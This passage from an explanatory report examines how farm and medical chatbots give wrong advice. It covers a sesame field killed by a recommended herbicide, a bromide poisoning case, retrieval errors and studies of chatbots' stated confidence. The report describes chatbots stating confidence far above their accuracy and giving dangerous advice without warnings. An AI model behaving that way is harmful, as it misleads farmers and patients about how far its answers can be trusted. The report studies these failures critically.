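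New errors also appeared as the story spread. The field covered about 25 acres, but OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui*, an AI-written entry in another collection, overstates the area sixfold by reporting mu as acres. TechSpot's *Farmer trusted AI after it gave good advice* (2026) gives the right area but calls the herbicides "flupyrimethalin" and "flusulfasulfaether", apparently because of a faulty translation. A sesame farmer who read that article would not have learned which product to avoid. Most of the articles seem to go back to Litchi News, so their number does not provide extra confirmation.

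### Bromide in place of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harm done by table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

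Bromide can replace chloride in the body and disrupt brain activity. The man began to hallucinate and tried to escape from the hospital, where doctors then held him against his will. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, about 230 times the top of the normal range. He stayed for three weeks and recovered.

Before that, he had noticed acne, tiredness, poor sleep and thirst, none of which points clearly to a salt substitute. On arrival he told the doctors he took no medicines or supplements. The hospital's blood test registered the bromide as chloride, and the doctors needed advice from poison specialists to work out the cause. A healthy person would have found it hard to trace these symptoms to the chatbot's answer, and the bromide had also made this man paranoid, and he blamed his neighbour.

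The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so it is unclear how wrong its advice was. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5, one of two versions he had probably used, what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It said that context mattered, but it included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors suspect that the answer the man read concerned some other use, such as cleaning. If so, he may have applied a correct answer about that use to his food.

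Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the doctors asked the chatbot about removing chloride from the diet, which would make its answer much harder to excuse, but the case report describes a question that did not mention food. The case is therefore good evidence that a man poisoned himself after consulting a chatbot, but weak evidence that the chatbot advised him to eat bromide. Either way, a doctor or pharmacist would probably have prevented the harm by asking what he wanted the substitute for.

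### From the source document to the answer

A wrong answer can begin well before the model writes anything. Farmer.Chat, the Digital Green chatbot now on trial in Kenya and Ethiopia, is a useful example because its developers have published how it works. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, describe the early version:

1. A farmer asks a question by text or voice, and software translates it into English.
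2. A language model works out what she wants, rephrases the question and splits it into parts if necessary.
3. The system searches a library of documents for relevant passages and ranks them.
4. A language model writes an answer from the best passages.
5. Software translates the answer back and can read it aloud.

Retrieval-augmented generation bases an answer on documents that someone can check. But each step uses the previous step's output without checking it, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the answer.

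The documents a chatbot draws on may be wrong. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and put fabricated studies of it online, which included a statement that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the condition to users who described their symptoms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* The article also cites a study in the *Lancet* in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims and the least reliable accepted more than half.

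Farmer.Chat avoids much of this by searching only documents that experts have vetted. But a sound document can still be wrong for the reader's farm. Advice on rice pests that suits Bihar, India, may not suit western Kenya, where the pests and the approved pesticides differ.

Farmer.Chat's library also has gaps. The system left about a quarter of questions unanswered, and in two-thirds of those cases the documents lacked the information. Getting no answer must frustrate farmers, but it is safer than getting an invented one.

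Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues tested retrieval on over 1,000 questions and found that, on average, 71% of the retrieved material was relevant. Irrelevant passages do harm only if the model uses them, which it sometimes does. The model also sometimes misinterprets the question, and one answer confused two diseases called blight.

To test the writing step, the developers had a language model split each answer into statements and check them against the retrieved passages. In nearly 80% of answers, more than 70% of the statements were supported, but in about 10% of answers, fewer than 30% were. If those rates were typical of the roughly 300,000 questions the service had handled, tens of thousands of answers were mostly unsupported.

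These scores measure whether the passages support an answer, not whether the answer is accurate. An answer that faithfully repeats an outdated document would get full marks, while a true statement missing from the passages would lower the score. An answer in the top group could also contain three sound statements and one unsupported pesticide dose.

### Training a model on experts' corrections

Digital Green has since compared a model's answers with experts' answers. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, had farming experts correct answers to nearly 12,000 questions for farmers in Bihar. They split the corrected answers into single facts, such as how much urea to apply 21 days after transplanting rice, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to produce facts like these. A second model turned the facts into friendly advice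 with safety precautions.

On 1,197 questions held back from training, the model included 26.2% of the facts in the experts' answers before training and 50.3% after. But the share of the model's facts that matched the experts' fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. An unmatched fact may still be true, since the experts may have left it out as unimportant. The experts also disagreed with one another about some details, such as timing, though they agreed on doses more than 90% of the time.

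Singh, Ganesh and colleagues accept this trade-off because they think omitting a dose or a precaution is riskier than including a slightly imprecise recommendation. That seems right for a safety instruction, but not for every kind of fact. Wu lost his sesame because the chatbot included an extra chemical, fomesafen, whereas omitting it would have left him with some weeds.

The researchers also checked answers to 200 pesticide questions for direct contradictions of the experts. They found about six with the untrained models (3.2%) and three with the trained system (1.4%). Doses more than twice the recommended amount were rare, with at most two in any version. The counts are too small to show that training reduced contradictions. Three in 200 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4.3%.

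Most of the models in this study are now old, and current ones probably do better. But better models would not supply a missing local document or a detail that the farmer left out.

### Lost in translation, or never mentioned

Farmer.Chat translates questions into English because its developers found that answers written directly in the farmer's language were worse. But translation software handles local dialects poorly. A mistranslated question is especially hard to catch, because the system may find good passages and accurately answer a question the farmer didn't ask. Checking the answer against those passages would not reveal the error.

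Farmers also ask incomplete questions. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the clarity of more than 20,000 farmers' questions. Among the most active 5% of users, 53% of questions were rated clear and about 42% somewhat clear. Among everyone else, "somewhat clear" was the most common rating. One farmer wrote just "Coffee spraying", which could refer to spraying for a fungus, an insect or a weed, and each needs a different chemical.

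The developers added buttons with suggested follow-up questions, which made up over 45% of interactions at peak times. The buttons help farmers who don't know what to ask next, but they do less to supply the details that the chatbot's advice depends on, such as what is growing in the field.

Medical chatbots have a similar weakness. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave 21 models 29 medical cases in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. The models did well once they had fuller information about a patient. Early on, with only a few facts, they tended to settle on an answer too soon, and about 80% of their answers failed. This early stage most resembles a patient typing in a symptom, although the 80% is not an error rate for ordinary health questions. As described earlier, people who tried written medical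 scenarios with a chatbot also often left out important symptoms.

Some questions already contain a mistaken assumption. In a *BMJ Open* study from the same month, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about subjects on which misinformation is common. One question asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. A good answer would first challenge the idea that raw milk is especially healthy. Just over half of the 250 answers were acceptable, and Tiller considered one in five of the others dangerous. The chatbots declined to answer only twice.

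Tiller chose questions to stress-test the chatbots and used the versions available in February 2025, so the error rate for everyday questions to current models is probably far below half. Still, people who have picked up a false belief online will ask questions that assume it.

### Questions the service was not built for

Users of a farm chatbot also have problems that an audit of its answers to farm questions doesn't cover. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, offered a ChatGPT-based assistant on WhatsApp to 832 recipients in rural Rwanda who had each received about $1,000. The charity expected them to ask about its programme, how to spend the money and how to run a business.

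People offered a WhatsApp service asked about marriages, market prices and sick children, among other things. One wrote, "Why does my child cough at night?" GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* counts 21,000 messages between November 2025 and April 2026, about 25 for each person offered the service. Use rose late at night, when clinics and offices were closed. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) adds that people asked questions they could not take to anyone else.

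GiveDirectly deliberately let people ask about anything, so the pilot cannot show how often people would ask off-topic questions if the service were limited to certain subjects. Farmer.Chat provides a rough comparison. About 23% of the questions it left unanswered, or about 6% of all questions, had nothing to do with farming. Farmer.Chat turned those questions away, while the assistant in Rwanda tried to answer.

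The assistant's weaknesses would have made errors more likely on the questions that mattered most, such as a parent's question about which clinic near a remote village is open and how to get there. Its Kinyarwanda was often poor, voice messages were slow and unreliable, and it knew much less about villages than about Kigali, the capital. GiveDirectly tested risky questions in advance, set the chatbot to refer people who asked them to its call centre, and had staff monitor the messages. It has not published a count of wrong answers or tracked what people did with the advice, so the records show demand for the assistant but provide little evidence about its safety.

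### From one user to the neighbours

Wrong advice causes harm only when someone acts on it, and people do act on health advice from chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a West Health and Gallup survey estimating that about 14 million Americans had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider because of something an AI told them, though many of them may have been right to skip it.

Users may pass farm advice on to their neighbours, who then act on it too. Many of Farmer.Chat's Kenyan users are lead farmers, whom the extension service selects to advise 15 to 30 others. In interviews, some said they first tried the chatbot's suggestions on a small part of their own land and shared them if they worked. This is a good way of catching mistakes that show up quickly. For example, a lead farmer who had sprayed fomesafen on a corner of her sesame would have seen the damage and not recommended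 it.

The filter works less well when the result is ambiguous. One lead farmer asked the chatbot about a cow with lumpy skin disease, got a solution and saved the cost of a vet. But most cattle recover from this disease anyway, so a recovery would be little evidence that the advice was right. Another lead farmer told the researchers that the chatbot's answers were "100% correct". Neighbours who get advice from her will probably not hear that it might be wrong.

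Experiments in Malawi suggest that farmers are fairly careful about whom they copy. *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2019) found that farmers were most convinced by people who belonged to the same group or farmed in similar conditions. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) studied the spread of a new planting method in 200 villages. The results fit a model in which many farmers adopt a method only after learning about it from several people.

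Both habits should slow the spread of bad advice. If one farmer in the village misunderstands an extension officer, the others will usually wait for a second opinion. But waiting helps much less if three neighbours recommend the same spray because they all asked the same chatbot, since they look like three separate sources to a fourth farmer.

### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

Suppose 1,000 extension officers each advise 500 farmers, every farmer follows the advice, and each officer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the officers' mistakes are independent, about 100 officers will be wrong and about 50,000 farmers will act on wrong advice. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5 officers, or just under 5,000 farmers.

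If a single system replaced the officers and sent the same advice to all 500,000 farmers, with the same 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of farmers harmed would still be 50,000, but the actual number would be either zero or all 500,000.

Real officers fall somewhere in between, because they attend the same courses and read the same manuals. The middle row below assumes a weak correlation of 0.1 between any two officers' mistakes. If one officer is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong rises from 10% to 19%.

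| Who gives the advice | Average number harmed | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 officers with independent errors | 50,000 | About 5,000 |
| 1,000 officers with slightly correlated errors | 50,000 | About 48,000 |
| One system with the same answer for everyone | 50,000 | 150,000 |

Even this slight correlation raises the standard deviation about tenfold, so the contrast between human advisers and software is smaller than the simple example suggests. Chatbots also give varying advice. In the British medical experiment, a model gave opposite advice to two people who described nearly the same symptoms. A thousand farmers who asked Wu's question might have received several different plans between them, some harmless. A recorded call that goes to every farmer in a state is much closer to the bottom row.

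How losses are spread matters even though the average loss is the same. A family that loses its crop can often borrow food or find work next door, but not if the whole district has lost its crop too. Shared advice also makes mistakes harder to notice. If one officer recommends too little fertiliser, farmers may notice better crops in the next officer's area, but if everyone gets the same advice, they have no better crops nearby for comparison and the poor harvest looks like the result of a bad year.

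When many farmers get the same advice from a central source, a dramatic mistake is easy to spot and can be corrected at that source. Half a million dead fields would be national news within days, while a single officer might repeat the same bad advice for years. Central advice is therefore most worrying when the effects of a mistake are too small or too slow for anyone to notice.

The example also exaggerates the damage by assuming that everyone follows the advice. The text messages in East Africa led only about two more farmers in every hundred to follow a recommendation. At that rate, a wrong message to 500,000 farmers would mislead about 10,000. But Wu had come to follow everything he was told, and each message would carry far more risk if all of a service's users behaved like him.

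### What case reports can show

The Chuzhou case shows that a farmer who doubts a chatbot can come to follow its advice on a decision that could lose him the crop, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Reporters read his conversation, so the case is more informative than the bromide case, where the crucial answer is missing.

Journalists and doctors tend to report unusual cases, such as a field that dies overnight or a forgotten form of poisoning. They rarely report on a farmer whose chatbot correctly told her to wait a week before spraying, or on one who killed his crop on the advice of a pesticide dealer. The news could therefore make chatbots seem more dangerous than they are, especially compared with the advice people would otherwise get.

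Other gaps in reporting make chatbots seem safer. A farmer who loses a tenth of her harvest to a wrong dose will probably blame the rain. If she does suspect the chatbot, she may be too embarrassed to say so, or have no reporter or complaints office to call. The man with bromide poisoning became the subject of a case report only because he reached a hospital where doctors identified a rare condition and, once he had improved, learned that he had used ChatGPT.

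Counting more cases cannot correct for these biases. Ten published reports could come from 100 similar losses if one in ten reaches the press, or from 10,000 if one in a thousand does. The number of people who asked a comparable question and came to no harm is also unknown.

A random sample of conversations would be much better for measuring how often answers are wrong. GiveDirectly, for example, could have nurses, agronomists and Kinyarwanda speakers grade the replies to 1,000 of its 21,000 messages. If they found 20 dangerous answers, the true rate would probably lie between about 1% and 3%. Staff could then phone the people who received those answers, warn them, and ask what they had done.

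## Tests of ways to convey uncertainty and limit risky advice

An operator that knows how often its advice is wrong can tell users how likely the advice is to be right, or withhold the riskiest advice. The most developed argument for giving users probabilities comes from monsoon forecasting. Conveying uncertainty is harder with chatbots, because their stated confidence is often unreliable and people interpret the same wording in different ways.

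### One forecast and two farmers

The monsoon messages that India's agriculture ministry sent to 38 million farmers in 2025 contained probabilities. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A farmer's best decision depends on the coming weather and on her soil, savings and other income. The forecaster knows more than she does about the weather but can't see her circumstances, and so can't simply tell her what to do.

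Suppose the first rains have fallen, and the forecast gives a 70% chance that they will continue and a 30% chance that they will stop for long enough to kill seedlings. Two farmers would each earn an extra $200 by sowing now if the rain continues. One has no savings and would lose $1,500 if it stops. Her action threshold is an 88% chance of continued rain, so she should wait. The other, whose family member earns a salary, would lose $300. Her threshold is 60%, so she should sow, and she gains $50 on average (0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 300).

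A yes-or-no message would be wrong for one of them. "Sow now" would cost the poorer farmer $310 on average, while "wait" would cost the other her $50. Aitken and colleagues prove that, on average, farmers do at least as well with calibrated probabilities as with a yes-or-no message made from them. A farmer can't recover the probability from a yes or no, so she can't apply her own threshold to it.

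The proof assumes that farmers understand the probability and respond sensibly. A farmer who takes "30%" to mean "it won't happen" might do better with a plain instruction from someone who knows that most farmers nearby are poor. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that understanding varies with the wording, and they designed the messages using focus groups with farmers. Although focus groups can catch confusing phrases, they don't measure how many of the 38 million understood the final text.

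### What the farmer already knows

Some farmers combine a forecast with their own expectations. Others rely on the forecast alone, which can leave them worse off if it leaves out something they know, such as whether the monsoon has reached their village, which every farmer knows by late June.

In one area at about 18°N, the historical average gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after 26 June. But that average includes all the years in which it arrived earlier, and if it hasn't come by 26 June, this can't be one of them. The researchers' figures imply that 100 typical years would divide roughly like this:

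| When the monsoon arrives | Years out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| By 26 June | 79 |
| In the following week | 9 |
| Later | 12 |

If a farmer is still waiting for the rains on 26 June, 21 possible years remain, and in 9 of those the rains arrive within a week. That is a chance of about 43%, or 42% in the researchers' calculation, which avoids the rounding.

Suppose a weather model gives a 25% chance for that week, but does not allow for the dry weeks so far. Although 25% is well above the historical 9%, a farmer who believes the forecast will be less ready for rain than one who ignores it. Aitken and colleagues therefore argue that a forecast should be issued only if it is more accurate than the updated probability. On their own, the AI weather models they tested did not meet this standard more than a week ahead.

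### Changed decisions as a test of value

Aitken and colleagues also argue that researchers can learn more about a forecast's value from farmers' decisions than from one season's profits. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, farmers pay for precautions, and no flood comes. A trial that year would show only what the precautions cost, however many farmers took part, because they all had the same weather. To measure the average benefit, researchers would have to repeat the trial over many years and regions.

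Even average profits can be a misleading measure of how well off a farmer is. If she fears a drought, she may be better off buying seed that yields less in most years but saves her from ruin in a bad one, despite earning less on average. Decisions can also be measured more precisely than profits, since pests and prices affect a farmer's profits but not which seed she bought in May.

Under the paper's assumptions, the number of farmers who benefit on average from a forecasting service is at least the number who change a decision because of one of its forecasts. These assumptions are demanding, because the forecasts must be calibrated and account for everything farmers think they account for, and farmers must understand them and choose well. Parasnath Tiwari, the farmer in Madhya Pradesh, would count as having benefited, although he switched crops because he took a forecast of when the rains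 would start as a sign of a long season.

Changed decisions are a reasonable test of a forecast if researchers already know it is calibrated and have a comparison group. They are a poor test of a chatbot because bad advice can also change decisions, as it did when Wu followed a chatbot's advice that killed his sesame.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers group forecasts by their stated probability and count how often the event happened in each group. A reliability diagram plots that frequency against the stated probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. For example, it rains after about 30% of the forecasts that gave a 30% chance of rain.

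The Brier score puts the quality of the forecasts into one number. For each forecast, it takes the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), squares it, and averages the results. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every week for ten weeks, and it rains in three of them, the score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. Other forecasts for the same ten weeks would score differently:

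| Forecast | Calibrated? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% every week | Yes | 0.21 |
| 80% every week | No | 0.46 |
| 60% in five weeks that include all the rainy ones, 0% in the rest | Yes | 0.12 |

The last forecast is much more useful to a farmer than the first, although both are calibrated. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every week is calibrated without telling her anything new.

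Aitken and colleagues tested monsoon forecasts for 2000 to 2024. NeuralGCM, one of the two AI models behind the 2025 messages, was overconfident. When it gave a high probability that the monsoon would arrive, the monsoon arrived less often than that probability implied. The researchers corrected this by adjusting the model's probabilities to match what had happened in other years. But at longer lead times, even the corrected model did worse on some measures than a forecast made by simply updating the historical average.

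The researchers got better results by blending both AI models with the updated historical probabilities, using a statistical method that weights each source differently for each week ahead. They count the monsoon as having arrived only if no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days, so predicting its arrival 15 days ahead would take a 45-day rainfall forecast. Current AI models can't forecast rain that far ahead, but records of past seasons help by showing how often an early wet spell turns out to be a false start.

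The blended forecasts were well calibrated. One week ahead, their Brier score was about 15% better than that of the updated historical probabilities. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted up to four weeks, or three in a separate test on the years 1965 to 1978. So for a farmer planning a month ahead, the forecast is only slightly more accurate than an estimate based on history and the weather so far. In 7 of the 28 areas where the ministry sent forecasts in 2025, the first message also came too late, after the monsoon had arrived by the researchers' definition.

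### How well chatbots' confidence matches their accuracy

Researchers can score a chatbot in the same way by asking it to give a probability with each answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as mathematics and spatial reasoning. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser. The worst by far was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Within each company's range, larger models did better than smaller ones. This matters for farm services, which have good reason to use small, cheap models.

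Newer models are still uneven. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several of them a quiz on reading charts:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

A model's average stated confidence can match its accuracy without helping anyone spot the wrong answers. Sánchez reports that in a harder test, which required searching through financial documents, models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

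An AI model's stated confidence can be far too high on very hard questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It gave itself a 62% chance on average and settled about 10%. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.351, whereas stating 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09.

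Tests on medical questions have found similar overconfidence. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that two publicly downloadable models were strongly overconfident in both languages. Adjusting a single number removed most of the error in their confidence. According to the study, this doesn't by itself make the confidence useful, because, like a constant 30% forecast, it can match average accuracy without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026), stated confidence and correctness were negatively related, so a user who trusted the more confident answers would have done worse than one who ignored the confidence.

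Real questions may be even harder for models than test questions. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that most medical tests include the correct answer among the options. When a patient leaves out an important symptom, the correct answer may not be among the possibilities the model considers. Users therefore have little reason to rely on a stated confidence of 90% unless the operator has checked its accuracy on similar questions in their language.

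### Confident wording and long answers

Most chatbots don't give their confidence as a percentage, so people have to judge an answer by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared people's judgements with the probabilities that models assigned internally to their answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the internal probabilities ranked the right one higher about 75% of the time. People who read the models' explanations ranked it higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

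The researchers then had the models rewrite their explanations to begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People were more confident when the wording was more certain. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, they found that participants judged the model's accuracy better. But participants' own answers to the questions were no more accurate; they could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

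Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, let people look for a better answer. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and allowed them to use any source they liked. Some also saw answers from an AI search tool, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge:

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
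| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Some answers with "There is uncertainty, but..." | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but..." | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

Only the first-person hedge significantly improved overall accuracy compared with unhedged answers. The group without AI did best partly because the AI was wrong half the time. By these figures, people shown unhedged answers would do better than people without AI only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time. With the first-person hedge, the threshold would be about 58%.

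The hedges appeared on random questions, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet on 34% of questions with a hedge and 23% of those without. The same hedges would be less useful to a farmer with no other source to consult. The first-person hedge also made people less willing to use the system, which would be a loss if its answers were usually good.

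Small differences in wording may greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". The gap is a rough estimate because the percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably received only about 25 judgements.

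Users can interpret confidence percentages and labels in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Their interpretations of "confidence" included the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, and how closely it followed its source. One user thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

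The same researchers showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer mattered, although their trust fell more after a wrong answer marked high-confidence.

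Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with a model's answers and marked the uncertainty in different ways. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step made them check other sources less. Neither method reliably improved their accuracy. Perhaps people assumed the unmarked parts were confirmed.

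Almost all of these participants were online workers or survey panel members in the United States, so we can learn little from the results about people who can't read well. Indian coffee farmers handled percentages well in simple games, but phone calls explaining probabilities barely changed how they reacted to wrong forecasts. A chatbot's hedge is harder to follow than a chance of rain, especially if software has translated it and read it aloud. If "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ as much as they seem to, a translator could change how many people follow the advice without changing its facts.

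### A trial of risk information in Nigeria

One trial now under way should show whether farmers benefit when a chatbot tells them about risk. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, describe a plan covering 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages in northern Nigeria. Every household can use a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, in the local language or English. The researchers divided the villages at random into four groups of 60:

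| Group | What the chatbot and researchers provide |
| --- | --- |
| Control | Fertiliser advice, rainfall forecasts and a single estimate of the return |
| Risk information | The same, plus how much harvests and prices might vary |
| Risk information and video | Also a short video about risk and how to ask the chatbot about it |
| Risk information and game | Also a game in which farmers invest in fertiliser, see what they earn and learn to ask how likely different returns are |

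The trial runs until the end of 2027 and has no results yet. Every group has the chatbot, so the trial can isolate the effect of adding risk information, though it can't show whether having a chatbot is better than having none. The earlier Nigerian trial of Nutrient Expert gives some reason to expect an effect, because net revenue rose significantly only among households that also heard how much maize prices might vary.

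The researchers will measure fertiliser use, trust, yields, profits and how well farmers understand risk. If risk information leads poorer farmers to buy less fertiliser and earn slightly less on average, that could still be a success, by the same argument as for drought-tolerant seed. The measure of understanding should show whether farmers who cut back understood the odds or were just frightened. The chatbot requires an Android phone, so the results may not apply to the poorest households.

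### Checking advice before it reaches the farmer

Operators can also put fixed rules around a language model, so that a dangerous answer never reaches the user. Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026), in *KrishokTech*, describe a chatbot for farmers in Bangladesh that works this way. The model drafts the answers, but separate software decides what to do with them:

- If a farmer asks for a treatment without naming her crop, the system asks which crop she means.
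- If she asks about potatoes but sends a photograph of rice, it asks her to choose between them.
- If she asks about certain dangerous chemicals, it refers her to a farm helpline. Questions about poisoning or self-harm go to the emergency number.
- If a drafted answer contains a dose that official guidance doesn't support, it deletes that sentence.

The rules mostly worked in tests. The system stopped all 30 treatment questions that named no crop and let through all 170 that did. It caught 114 of 118 wrong doses that the researchers inserted into answers and removed no correct ones. It detected 453 of 454 conflicts between a question and its photograph, though 400 of these conflicts were artificial.

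Before Reza and colleagues added the controls, 36.5% of searches returned guidance that mentioned the wrong crop. A filter reduced this to zero, but that count included only crop names on the filter's list. Of 30 filtered results the researchers checked by hand, four still mentioned another plant, such as carrot. They acknowledge this limitation. They haven't measured whether farmers make better decisions.

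The six crops the system covers don't include sesame. Green Shield, a Chinese model for crop protection, is closer to what Wu needed. According to Xinhua's *China unveils its first open-source AI model for crop protection* (2026), the model checks every chemical it recommends against China's pesticide register to confirm that the chemical isn't banned, that it is approved for the crop and that the dose is within limits. If any check fails, the model blocks the suggestion and corrects it.

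Green Shield's developers launched it about six weeks before Wu sprayed his field. If the register doesn't list fomesafen for sesame, as the dealer's account suggests, the check should have blocked that recommendation. But a check on crops and doses might not catch every such mistake. Four approved chemicals might still harm a crop when mixed, and a product that is safe when aimed at weeds might not be safe when sprayed from a drone. The article relies on the developers' description and gives no test results.

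Designers can also choose whether to show users what the system has removed. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) found in an experiment with 148 people that deleting doubtful statements or making them vaguer led to more trust than highlighting them. The extra trust was reasonable in this experiment because human reviewers had identified the false statements, and hiding them made the answers more accurate. An automatic filter would miss some false statements, and people would then trust those more. KrishokTech avoids part of this problem by letting the farmer see which claim it removed and why.

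### The cost of refusing

If a chatbot withholds advice about a pest and the farmer asks a pesticide dealer instead, she may get worse advice than the chatbot would have given. Cole and Fernando found that dealers in Gujarat often recommended pesticides that no longer worked.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 pesticide questions and gets 10 wrong. A filter withholds 15 of the answers, 8 of them wrong and 7 right, so 2 wrong answers get through. The total number of farmers who end up with wrong advice depends on where the other 15 go:

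| Where the 15 farmers turn | How often that source is right | Farmers with wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is no filter | – | 10 |
| A poor dealer | 40% | 11 |
| A better dealer | 60% | 8 |
| An agronomist | 95% | About 3 |

This is quite a good filter, since it catches 8 of the 10 errors, but it leads to more errors if farmers go to the dealer who gives poor advice instead. Of the 15 withheld answers, 7 (47%) were right, so withholding them reduces errors only if the alternative is right more often than that on the same questions. Withholding can still be worthwhile with a less accurate alternative if the chatbot's errors are much more harmful than the dealer's, since the wrong herbicide can destroy the crop, while an ineffective spray wastes money.

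In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who got no AI answers did better than those who got unhedged ones, because they could search the web and the AI was wrong half the time. If the AI had refused to answer, it would have helped the people who got unhedged answers, but the same refusal could harm a mother who can't search the web and lives far from a clinic.

Operators can reduce the harm from withholding advice by withholding less of it. Deleting one unsupported dose does less damage than refusing to answer the whole question, though a farmer left with only a product name may guess how much to use. If the system asks which crop she means, she can answer in a few seconds. Offering something else also helps. Do and Geyer cite an experiment in which people found a refusal less frustrating when the chatbot offered to discuss a related subject. While KrishokTech waits for a farmer to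 name her crop, it gives her some advice that doesn't involve chemicals.

### General disclaimers and specific warnings

The simplest precaution is a disclaimer that the advice may be wrong. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 but only 0.97% in 2025, and recommended making them compulsory.

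Models still commonly advise people to see a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. When the person asking was a patient or caregiver, 95% of the answers recommended seeing a professional, though only 14% said the model was not a doctor or not qualified.

Many of those patients may well have needed a professional. But if a chatbot gives the same recommendation almost every time, it does little to help people tell an urgent problem from a minor one. Suppose 10% of users have an urgent problem, and the chatbot recommends seeing a doctor to all of them and to 95% of everyone else. A user who gets the recommendation should raise her estimate that her problem is urgent from 10% to only about 10.5%.

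*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that repeating a general warning, such as that an answer "may be inaccurate", can also make people trust the answer more, because they may take the warning as a sign of honesty. A few participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues thought the AI hedged to avoid blame or to seem more thoughtful. Neither belief would give them a reason to check the answer. People can also overlook a general warning, as Wu did.

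A warning specific to his decision might have said that fomesafen kills broadleaf crops such as sesame, and that he should spray one corner and wait a day before doing the rest. He could then have tested the advice without risking the whole field. The experiments on hedges give some indirect support for such specific warnings, since people searched more on the particular questions where the AI expressed doubt. But a chatbot that recommends fomesafen for sesame by mistake is unlikely to add that warning itself, so it would have to come from a separate source, such as the pesticide register.

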